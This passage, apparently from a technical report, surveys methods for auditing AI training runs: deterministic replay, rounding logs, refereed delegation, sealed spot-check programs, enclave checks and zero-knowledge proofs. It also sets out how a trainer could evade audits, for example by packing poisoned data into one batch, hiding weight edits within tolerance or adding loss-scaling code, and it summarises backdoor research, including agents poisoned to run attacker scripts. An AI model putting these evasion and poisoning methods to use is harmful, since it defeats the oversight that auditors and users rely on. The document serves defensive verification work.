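The most direct approach is to replay training on the same type of chip with the same software, using only deterministic operations. Replays with these settings still had large errors in the 2021 experiments on image classifiers, but Xia and colleagues got exact matches with modern language models. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. When they replayed 2,100 steps from saved checkpoints, every step matched bit for bit. In the two models they compared with ordinary training, next-token accuracy differed by no more than 0.011 percentage points.

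The trainer pays for this in speed. The table shows how much longer each step took with deterministic operations and full record-keeping:

| Length of each training text | Model with 1.5 billion weights | Model with 7 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 tokens | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| 1,024 tokens | 37.6% | 25.9% |
| 2,048 tokens | 78.6% | 49.9% |

The deterministic operations accounted for nearly all of the extra time, while hashing and storing the records added less than 1 per cent. The overhead fell with model size but rose steeply with text length. Frontier training uses larger models and longer texts, so these figures don't show how large the overhead would be there.

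Xia and colleagues also ran a complete audit of a 100-step run on the 7-billion-weight model, with a checkpoint every five steps. They had planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random, favoring unusual-looking ones. The first seven passed. The eighth was step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the replay produced 0.085. By then the auditor had replayed 34 steps and taken about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself.

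Preferring unusual steps helped the auditor find changed learning rates but not skipped updates. In 200-step runs with five altered steps, the most unusual 15 per cent of steps always included three of the five when the researchers had quadrupled the learning rate, but at most one when they had skipped updates. In timed audits of a smaller model, each planned to have a 90 per cent chance of picking an altered step, the preference cut the auditor's time by 49 or 67 per cent for changed learning rates and increased it by 38 per cent for skipped updates. Planning these audits required knowing how the trainer had cheated, which a real auditor would not know.

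### Getting the same result on different chips

A regulator may not own the type of chip the trainer used, and different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make the results match. The trainer does each calculation in 64-bit numbers and rounds the result to 32 bits after every layer. Results from different chips usually differ only in the digits that rounding removes, so the rounded results are usually the same.

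Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded ones. Suppose both sides round to two decimal places. If the trainer's chip computes 2.12499 and the auditor's computes 2.12501, the trainer gets 2.12 and the auditor gets 2.13. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor follows the log and rounds down too.

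Copying every rounding direction would create new errors. If the trainer has 2.12001 and the auditor has 2.11999, the trainer rounds down to 2.12 and the auditor rounds up to 2.12. An auditor who copied "down" would get 2.11. So the trainer logs a direction only for values near a halfway point and marks the rest "ignore".

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from random weights and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. The trainer's and auditor's weights matched exactly for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types. With rounding but no log, the runs still diverged. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

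Storage is the larger problem. After compression, the log took up 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 96 MB for ResNet-50. At that rate, the 100 epochs of ResNet-50 training would produce about 7.5 TB of logs, for a model whose weights take up 92 MB. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 roundings per step, so almost all of the log is unnecessary, but the trainer can't tell in advance which roundings will come out differently on another chip. Coarser rounding eliminated the disagreements in these tests but made training slower.

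A dishonest trainer might also choose the logged directions to steer the model. A step with 20 borderline values allows about a million combinations, all of which still come from the declared data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a particular backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to future work. An auditor can at least count the corrections and object if there are far more than expected.

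Another approach fixes the order of the additions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library built at Gensyn, a company that wants to pool many untrusted GPUs into a market for computing. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of many products. RepOps lets a chip work on different entries at the same time but adds up the terms of each entry in a fixed order. This requires no log, but the chip can do less of its work in parallel. With RepOps, training a Llama model with about 1 billion weights took 67 per cent longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374 per cent longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126 per cent longer.

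The version Arun and colleagues tested used only 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time. Large training runs split each step among many GPUs and then add up the partial results, so the order of those additions has to be fixed as well. The researchers leave this to future work.

Donaghy and colleagues used exact arithmetic throughout the pretraining of OPEN-1B, a language model with 1 billion weights. They did the matrix multiplications with 8-bit integers, which give the same sum in any order. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun any step on a Mac, an ordinary processor or a consumer GPU. But the multiplications took several times as long as in standard training. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it did worse on benchmarks. The same slowdown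 would be a major sacrifice for a frontier developer.

### Finding the disputed step

Suppose an auditor reruns all 18,000 steps of a training run with exact arithmetic and gets different final weights. The auditor says the trainer cheated, and the trainer says the auditor made a mistake. A judge can find out who is right without repeating the whole run.

Srivastava and colleagues use a search by halving, adapted from a method for settling disputes on blockchains. Both sides hash the weights after every step and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. The judge then proceeds as follows:

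1. Compare the two hashes after step 9,000.
2. If they match, the dispute lies in the second half of the run. If they differ, it lies in the first half.
3. Compare the hashes in the middle of that half, and continue in the same way.

In each round, the two sides agree on the weights at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree on those at its end. Each round halves the stretch, from 18,000 steps to 9,000, then 4,500, and so on, until a single step remains after 15 rounds. The judge loads the weights that both sides accept, runs that step and sees whose result is right. This check also exposes an auditor who made a false accusation. A trainer who refuses to supply a hash in time fails the audit.

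Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-weight model on an ordinary processor, so in their protocol, Verde, each side logs only about 20 checkpoints at first instead of hashing the model after every step. The referee finds the first checkpoint that differs, and both sides rerun the steps between the previous checkpoint and that one, logging 20 more along the way. For a run of 18,000 steps, the gap between checkpoints shrinks from 900 steps to 45, then to at most 3 and finally to 1, so four rounds are enough. Each side repeats less than 6 per cent of its training. With 100 checkpoints per round, the repeated share drops to about 1 per cent, but storage for an 8-billion-weight model rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

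Verde then continues the search inside the disputed step. Both sides send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation where their hashes differ. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the hashes show where it came from. The referee does arithmetic only when the inputs agree and the outputs don't, and Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

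### One honest party

Verde is a form of refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to several providers and compares their answers. If the answers differ, a referee eliminates the wrong ones. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

The method fails if no provider is honest. Providers who all give the same false answer never trigger a dispute, and if they give different false answers, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts it. Arun and colleagues warn that providers might collude, or might all rent machines in the same data centre and suffer the same fault.

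This condition is hard to meet for a frontier model. The referee does very little work, but a second provider has to repeat the entire training run, which at least doubles the computing bill. The second provider also needs the data and the starting weights, so a developer might have to show its most valuable secrets to a competitor. Refereed delegation is more practical for fine-tuning, where hiring a second provider costs much less.

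### Checking steps while the model trains

Liu and Sharma avoid the second training run by checking the first one as it happens. Their system, Training Witnesses, places a sealed program on the trainer's own machines. For each update, the program goes through these steps:

1. It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch.
2. After the trainer has computed the update, it records the fingerprint of the new weights and the hash of the new optimizer state.
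3. It draws a random number from a hash of these entries, mixed with a secret. One step in 100, on average, is selected for a check.
4. If the step is selected, it reruns the declared update and compares the weights' fingerprint and the entire optimizer state. It also picks one weight at random and puts the original and recomputed values in the record.
5. It links the entry to the previous one, signs it and replaces the signing key.

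The steps to check are drawn after the trainer has committed to a result, so the trainer can't choose to cheat only on steps that won't be checked. The rerun happens moments later on the same machines, so differences between chip types don't affect it.

The declared update must not draw on a hidden source of data. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma use the export features of JAX and PyTorch, the two main software frameworks for training, which can turn one training step into a closed program whose only inputs are those listed. The sealed program measures and signs this export, then uses it for every rerun.

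An auditor can also search the record for specific wording, which the memorization test does not allow. For every batch, the record contains a short hash of each run of consecutive tokens of a chosen length. To check whether a benchmark question was in the training data, the auditor hashes the question in the same way and looks for a match. If there is none, and the record is genuine, that exact wording was not in any batch, though a paraphrase might have been.

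### The projection and its blind spot

Hashing all the weights at every step would slow training too much, so the fingerprint covers only a projection of them. The program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, narrower matrix Q and hashes the result:

r = θQ

Suppose a row of the matrix contains the weights 2, 5 and 1, and the projection is their sum, 8. Changing any one weight changes the sum, so a cheat who wants to keep it at 8 has to change at least two, for instance by raising the first by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1. If the projection contains several independent sums, more weights have to change together. Liu and Sharma prove that with *l* randomly chosen projections, any change to a row that leaves every projection unchanged must alter at least *l* + 1 weights.

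This is why the program also tests one randomly chosen weight. The more weights a hidden change touches, the likelier that test is to hit one of them. For a single false update, the resulting bound is

P(undetected) ≤ 1 − p · G / N

where p is the chance that the program checks the step, N is the number of weights in the model and G is the smallest number that a change invisible to the projection could alter. (The full bound includes a further, negligible chance of breaking the cryptography.)

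The bound is very weak if the change is small. In a model with 100 million weights, a hidden change to 101 of them gives G/N of about one in a million. If the auditor checks 1 per cent of steps, the guaranteed chance of detection is about one in 100 million.

The proof gives much better protection against training on the wrong data. Such training normally changes the optimizer state, which the program compares in full, so every false step has at least a 1 per cent chance of detection. If 500 steps are false, the chance that all of them go undetected is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. But a trainer could leave the optimizer state unchanged and edit the weights directly, in a way the projection does not detect. The proof offers almost no assurance against such an edit, so it matters whether one could do anything useful.

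### Attempts to get past the projection

Liu and Sharma tested this on a model with 100 million weights. They assumed the attacker knows the projection, since it appears in the record. The attacker takes an honestly trained model and tries to change its predictions on one set of short passages while preserving its predictions on another. They tried penalizing any movement of the projection, and also restricted every change to directions that the projection doesn't measure.

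The attacks could not change the targeted predictions much without also damaging the model's ordinary ones. The projection detected every plotted result at a threshold of about one part in 100,000. In exact arithmetic, a change confined to the blind spot would not affect the projection, so these detections presumably depend on rounding errors left by the attack. An attacker who canceled those errors might do better. The experiment is encouraging, but it tested only one kind of search on a small model and does not close the gap in the proof.

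In other tests, Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training sequences. With 1 per cent of steps checked, the system caught these changes almost every time once they reached the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. It caught added data, which Choi and colleagues' memorization test missed. However, Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which produced many false steps that a check could catch. A trainer who put all the hidden data into one step would have only a 1 per cent chance of being caught.

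The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the system running, training the largest model across two H100 GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In the model with 100 million weights, the extra time came mainly from copying the optimizer state to the computer's main memory, in case the program selects that step, and from pausing training while the program writes its record. When a model is spread over several GPUs, they spend part of their time waiting for data from each other, and the copying can happen during those waits. That should help in larger runs too, although the largest model was tested on only two GPUs and larger runs can use thousands.

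Liu and Sharma compare their system, Training Witnesses, with the approach in *Probabilistic Audits for Verifiable Training and Outcome Improvement in Decentralized Learning* (Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, 2026), which also detects false steps by replaying randomly chosen ones. Training Witnesses was much faster in the comparison, where the other approach copied the full training state at each step. Training Witnesses still copies the optimizer state, but training waits for the copy to finish only when the program selects a step, and the projection is quick enough to compute at every update.

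### Trusting the sealed program

All of this depends on a program that runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma hide its keys inside scrambled code and assume that the trainer cannot extract, alter or imitate it. The program shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code. It checks that nobody has modified its functions and refuses certain operations, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort.

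They gave a language model, Kimi K3, eight hours to reverse-engineer the program and produce a valid record that omitted some of the training data, but it failed. They call this a minimal exercise. A frontier developer could spend far more time, use stronger models, and would have a much larger motive to cheat than a researcher seeking a higher leaderboard rank.

The formal proof assumes something stronger than scrambling, such as a cryptographic proof that the sealed program ran correctly. That would take much more computation, so the 1.19-fold slowdown applies only to the scrambled version. Special hardware could provide another kind of seal.

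The auditor also needs to know the starting weights. For pretraining, these can come from a public random procedure. For fine-tuning, the auditor receives an existing model and the record begins there, so the record won't reveal anything already hidden in that model. Liu and Sharma claim only that the auditor can inspect such models.

Restarts also need a rule, because a trainer who could abandon any run in which a check caught a false step could keep trying until a run passed. Each run therefore gets a single-use number, and the auditor treats an abandoned run as a failure. Large runs often crash for innocent reasons, so an auditor would need some way to allow genuine restarts.

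### Checking a confidential model in blocks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that relies on secure hardware instead. It is for clients who pay a company to fine-tune a model but cannot see its weights. The training runs on ordinary GPUs, while the checks run in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running.

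A whole language model doesn't fit into the enclave, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks of a few layers over several steps, for example layers 5 to 8 during steps 17 to 32. The company stores the numbers that pass between neighbouring blocks, along with the weights and optimizer state at each block's start and end, and sends hashes of all these to the client. The enclave can then recompute a block from the stored values at the block's edges, without the rest of the model. The output of one block must match the input of the next, which links the checks on separate blocks.

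Depending on block size, this added 11 to 28 per cent to the training time of a model with 14 billion weights and 18 to 36 per cent for one with 8 billion. The larger model also needed 179 to 304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples, so a job with 100,000 examples would need roughly 9 to 15 TB. Recomputing one block in an enclave took 30 to 122 seconds, while ordinary training on all 2,048 examples took 115 seconds.

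Jin and colleagues accept small differences between the recorded and recomputed numbers, so training doesn't need deterministic operations unless the company stores fewer checkpoints to save space. This reintroduces a tolerance that a cheat could exploit. In their tests, poisoning a model through its weights required changes far larger than the rounding errors. This is good evidence that the tolerance is too small for the attacks they tried, but an exact comparison would also rule out attacks nobody has thought of yet.

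They calculate the chance of detection for a cheat who knows the system and disturbs as few blocks as possible. These figures are for the 8-billion-weight model, with blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| What the company does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisons a tenth of the data | 20% | 35.9% |
| Changes a tenth of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

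Poisoned data has to enter through the first layers, so a client who suspects it can check just the input blocks, which cover those layers. Jin and colleagues consider an earlier attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples, which would occupy at least 22 input blocks of four steps each. Checking a tenth of all input blocks would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This shortcut doesn't help against a company that edits the weights directly, because the edit could be in any layer.

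## Catching backdoors that need only a few documents

Random checks work well against a trainer who falsifies much of a run, but planting a backdoor may take only a few false steps. When fewer steps are false, an auditor has to replay more of the run to have the same chance of catching one.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose an auditor replays each step with probability p, as Liu and Sharma's sealed program does, and a replay always exposes a false step. The chance of missing one false step is 1 − p. If the auditor chooses each step independently, the chance of missing all k false steps is (1 − p)ᵏ, so

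P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table shows the chance of detection when p is 1 per cent, and the value of p needed for a 99 per cent chance.

| False steps | Chance of detection when p is 1% | p needed for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 37% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.5% |
| 459 | 99% | 1% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run. If an auditor checks 1 per cent of the steps, ten false steps are as likely to escape detection in a run of 18,000 steps as in a run of a million, though checking the longer run takes far more computation.

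An auditor with a fixed budget may instead pick q of the run's m segments at random. If k segments are false, the chance of detection is

P(detection) = 1 − C(m − k, q) / C(m, q)

where C(m, q) is the number of ways to choose q segments from m. With a single false segment, this comes to q/m. In a run of 180 segments, an auditor who replays 18 has a 10 per cent chance of catching one false segment and a 66 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. A 99 per cent chance requires 179 segments in the first case and 65 in the second. Certainty requires m − k + 1 segments, which is 171 if ten are false and all 180 if only one is. So an auditor who wants to be certain of catching a single false segment has to repeat the whole training run.

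For the same amount of computation, an auditor is more likely to catch a brief falsification by replaying single steps than by replaying long segments. If a trainer falsifies ten steps in a row, they will probably all fall in one long segment, and an auditor who replays 1 per cent of the segments has about a 1 per cent chance of picking it. Replaying 1 per cent of the steps, chosen individually, raises the chance of picking at least one falsified step to 9.6 per cent. But each replay needs the full training state just before the step, so someone has to check the steps during the run or store many more checkpoints.

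### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how much poisoned text a backdoor needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

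The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Under that assumption, a longer run contains more false steps, which helps the auditor. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a longer run gives the auditor no such advantage.

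Souly and colleagues considered outsiders who plant documents on the web for a developer to collect. But a trainer could also deliberately train on 250 poisoned documents and leave them out of the declared data. The training record would then be false for every step whose batch included one. In the 18,000-step GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues, 250 documents scattered at random would land in about 248 different batches. An auditor who checked 1 per cent of the steps would have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one false step.

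### Packing the poison into one batch

The trainer could make detection less likely by putting all the poisoned documents in one batch. These documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens, which fits in the GPT-2 run's batch of 491,520. Only one step would then be false, and the chance of detection would fall to 1 per cent.

It is less clear whether the backdoor would still work. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, this time using a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They put poison in every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and poisoned 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the examples in those batches. The frequency of poisoned batches hardly mattered, but the model needed more poisoned examples in total when those batches were more heavily poisoned. They suspect that a model has to take several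 steps in a row on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

They also tried batches made up entirely of poisoned data. Four such batches were enough for a strong effect, whether they came early, halfway through or near the end of the original run. The table compares the options for a trainer.

| Where the poison goes | False steps | Chance of detection when p is 1% | Did the backdoor work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
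| 250 documents at random | about 248 | 92% | Yes, at all four model sizes |
| Four batches of pure poison | 4 | 3.9% | Yes, with 1,024 poisoned texts per batch |
| 250 documents in one batch | 1 | 1% | Not tested |

The four batches contained about 16 times as many poisoned texts as the scattered attack. But a trainer can write any number of them, so the number of false steps is the more important limit. After five such batches and about 1,000 clean steps, the backdoor had weakened but still sometimes worked.

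A batch containing only poisoned documents might be detectable in other ways. Gibberish is hard to predict, so the loss would jump, and the update might be unusually large. In the Pythia experiment, the model at first also responded to phrases that only resembled the trigger, although this faded during later clean training. An auditor who checks unusual steps first would have a better chance than the table suggests, unless the trainer has falsified the figures used to identify those steps.

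### Backdoors that do more damage

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor with a more complex effect than producing gibberish. It would let an attacker take over a user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in a user's own request.

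This attack took far more poisoned data. When that data made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of requests with such a path, and on 10 per cent of requests with the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of requests in a single training run. With 250, the attack never worked in any test.

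These results are encouraging for an auditor looking for undeclared data. At 0.1 per cent, the poison amounts to 100 million tokens, which would fill about 203 batches of the GPT-2 run's size. Even if the trainer packed it into as few batches as possible, checking 1 per cent of steps would catch it 87 per cent of the time. But at a fixed share of poison, the attack was more effective on larger models, and frontier models have far more than 4 billion weights.

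The attackers in this experiment could also add documents only to the pretraining data, and the backdoor had to survive three later stages of clean training. A trainer could poison those later stages directly. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model, about 100 poisoned examples at the end of the run were enough to make it comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. With 32 examples per batch, the poisoned examples and an equal number of harmless counterparts would take up about seven steps. Checking 1 per cent of steps would catch at least one of those seven about 7 per cent of the time. Putting the poisoned examples at the end failed when the learning rate shrank towards zero there, as it does in many training schedules, but the trainer could choose a different schedule.

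### Small edits within the tolerance

These calculations assume that replaying a false step always exposes it. But an auditor who accepts small differences can replay a step that used poisoned documents and still miss them. If 250 documents were scattered over the 18 segments of the GPT-2 run, they would make up about 0.005 per cent of each segment. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues reported detecting by replay was 1/32 of a segment, which is more than 600 times larger.

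A trainer can also skip the documents and edit the weights directly. The edit can be as small as the rounding differences in honest training and still have a much larger effect, because the trainer chooses its direction. Suppose one unit of a network takes 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. A trigger produces a known pattern of inputs. The trainer raises a weight by 0.001 wherever the pattern has +1 and lowers it by 0.001 wherever it has −1.

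When the trigger appears, all 10,000 changes push the same way and the total rises by 10. On an unrelated input, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.1. Random rounding differences of 0.001 per weight would also move it by about 0.1. The edit and the rounding differences have the same Euclidean length, 0.1, so an auditor who measures only the distance between two sets of weights cannot tell them apart.

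Small edits can also add up. Each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint that already contains any earlier edits, so the auditor sees only the edit made since then. A trainer who made an edit just within the tolerance in each of 18 segments could move the weights by up to 18 times the tolerance, unless later training pushed them back. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot detect small changes to the weights and that such changes could create a backdoor.

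Exact replay allows no tolerance in which to hide an edit. If a trainer spread an edit over thousands of steps, all of those steps would be false, and the auditor would almost certainly check one of them. The trainer would have to make the whole edit in a single step. A random check would probably miss that step, although a large edit might stand out in the record.

Without a record, an auditor may be unable to recognise such an edit. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained image classifiers by changing a small part of the final layers and hiding the change with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked at least 93 per cent of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The researchers prove that telling a backdoored model from a clean one with similar noise is at least as hard as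 a statistical problem that experts believe no practical algorithm can solve.

An auditor with an exact record doesn't need to solve that problem, because the noise itself changes the weights, and they would no longer match those the declared training produces. The auditor would know that someone had altered the model, but not whether the alteration was a backdoor.

### A true record of a poisoned run

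Even if the auditor replays every training step exactly and gets matching results, the model may still have a backdoor, because the declared data may contain poisoned documents. Replaying a step on a poisoned document reproduces the effect of the poison, so the results still match.

A backdoor can enter the training data without the trainer's knowledge. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied attackers who post poisoned comments on ordinary web pages. They estimate that each comment has a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in a training dataset. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Allowing for lower rates, the researchers put the number between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

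Malicious code can also pass every check if the trainer has declared it. For example, one line of the training program might multiply the loss by 50 whenever a document contains a certain phrase, so that a handful of poisoned documents has the effect of many. The replay runs the same line and gets the same weights. Someone has to read the code and understand why the line is there to catch it.

Filtering the data is difficult because the filter must catch nearly all the poison. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and the filter removes 99 per cent of them, 250 remain. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000 would also raise 200,000 false alarms in a collection of 200 million. The most effective poison that Hu and colleagues tested looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix, and mentioned in passing that a certain path should lead to the command.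 Standard capability tests did not reveal the backdoor either, since poisoned and clean models scored about the same.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

There might be no perfect way to test a finished model for backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor and later sells customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as a different last digit in the loan amount.

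The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The backdoored model treats part of the input as a signature and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Someone who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original unless they can forge signatures. This works for any model, but an auditor who can read the weights might notice the part that checks the signature.

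The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models that first pass the input through a layer of random numbers. The trainer draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then trains on the declared data as agreed. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

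Such a backdoor would also survive a complete replay, because every training step is genuine and the starting weights look random. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a cryptographic proof of correct training would have to cover the random numbers. They suggest that the auditor supply them, that the trainer prove they were drawn properly, or that several independent servers generate them together. Choi and colleagues' rule, which derives the seed for the starting weights from a hash of the data, should also leave the trainer almost no room to insert a pattern. This holds only if the program that turns the seed into weights is public and contains no pattern of its own.

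Later work has both extended and weakened these results. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers. Its backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect it from the weights. The first layer must be random numbers that training never changes, and the remaining layers must not enlarge or shrink differences between their inputs too much. Once again, only the random numbers differ from those of an honest run.

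Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in one of the 2022 constructions. The secret key gives its holder no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well. Another later method works for language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues call it far from practical, partly because even the honest models would need to contain scrambled circuits. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could be undetectable in general models when the auditor sees the weights. None of these constructions matches how developers normally train a frontier language model.

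*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some reassurance about poisoned data. If a model can learn a rule for recognizing triggers from poisoned examples, anyone with the same number of examples, correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers, could learn it in the same way. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the model cannot learn it either, and the attack fails.

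Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on a single number in a secret position. The backdoored models recognised it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same number of examples reached 85 to 93 per cent. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and neither the backdoored models nor the defenders did better than chance.

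The result covers only backdoors whose secret reaches the model through the training labels. It doesn't cover backdoors that rely on direct edits to the weights, manipulated random numbers or inputs designed around a secret key. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. An accurate training record helps because it contains the poisoned examples, though they may be among hundreds of millions of others.

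A defender may be able to disable a backdoor that nobody can find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some tasks, a defender can remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it. The method requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure, which a language model's tasks generally lack.

### A fixed collection to search

A true record still narrows the search, because everything the model learned came from a known dataset, program and set of random numbers, which the trainer can't change after publishing the commitments. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can search the whole dataset for it. The largest of Souly and colleagues' runs used 260 billion tokens, or roughly a terabyte of text at about four characters per token. Searching that much text takes very little computation compared with training.

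An auditor can also search for poisoned documents long after training. Suppose that two years after a model's release, someone discovers that an odd phrase makes it leak passwords. The auditor searches the committed data and finds 250 documents containing the phrase. The record shows when in the run the model trained on them, and the documents may show who wrote them. Other developers can check whether they used the same pages. This is easier than filtering, because the auditor needs only one poisoned document to start looking for others like it.

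If the phrase isn't in the data, the result is harder to interpret. The record may be false, the code may have introduced the phrase, or the model may have picked up the behaviour by accident. The attacker may also have used indirect poison. Souly and colleagues describe research in which a model learned to respond to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

None of this works if the trainer has deleted the data. A hash can confirm that a dataset is the original, but nobody can rebuild the dataset from the hash. An audit agreement should therefore require the trainer to keep the data, the code and the random seeds for as long as anyone uses the model.

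## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

An auditor needs the training data to search it for a trigger, and needs both the data and the weights to replay a training step. A frontier developer may refuse to share either. A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the developer keep both secret. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define such a proof as one that shows a private model is the result of running a public training algorithm on a committed dataset.

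A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step, not just a sample, so it would not help the trainer to pack undeclared documents into a single batch, which would probably defeat spot checks. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the data, which is a separate property from being short. People often use the term for any short proof of a computation, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes as a misuse. Even an auditor who may see all the data would benefit from a short proof, because checking it takes seconds, while retraining the model takes months.

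### Turning a step into equations

The trainer commits to the dataset and the starting weights, then writes each update as a set of equations between whole numbers. To do this, the trainer uses fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of decimal places. If the one-weight model keeps one place, its weight of 2.6 becomes 26 tenths. The step on example B (x = 2, y = 4, learning rate 0.1) then becomes four equations:

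1. Prediction: 26 × 2 = 52
2. Error: 52 − 40 = 12
3. Gradient: 2 × 12 × 2 = 48
4. Update: 10 × 26 − 48 = 212 = 10 × 21 + 2

The new weight is 21 tenths, with a remainder of 2 that the trainer discards. The trainer also has to prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 9, because otherwise a new weight of 11 tenths with a remainder of 102 would satisfy the last equation too.

Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, which gives a trainer another way to cheat. Modulo 101, for example, 212 counts as 10, so a trainer could submit a new weight of 1 with a remainder of 0. Real systems use much larger primes, often with about 77 digits, but the trainer still has to prove that no intermediate number was large enough to wrap around. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a malicious trainer can cause such overflows on purpose to make a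 false model look valid.

In a real network, the equations cover every intermediate value in the forward pass, the gradients and the update. Proving a single fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The computation fits on one 80 GB chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

### Proving a matrix product with sum-check

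Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of matrix products. The sum-check protocol lets an auditor confirm a product without repeating it. Suppose the trainer claims that A times B is C:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

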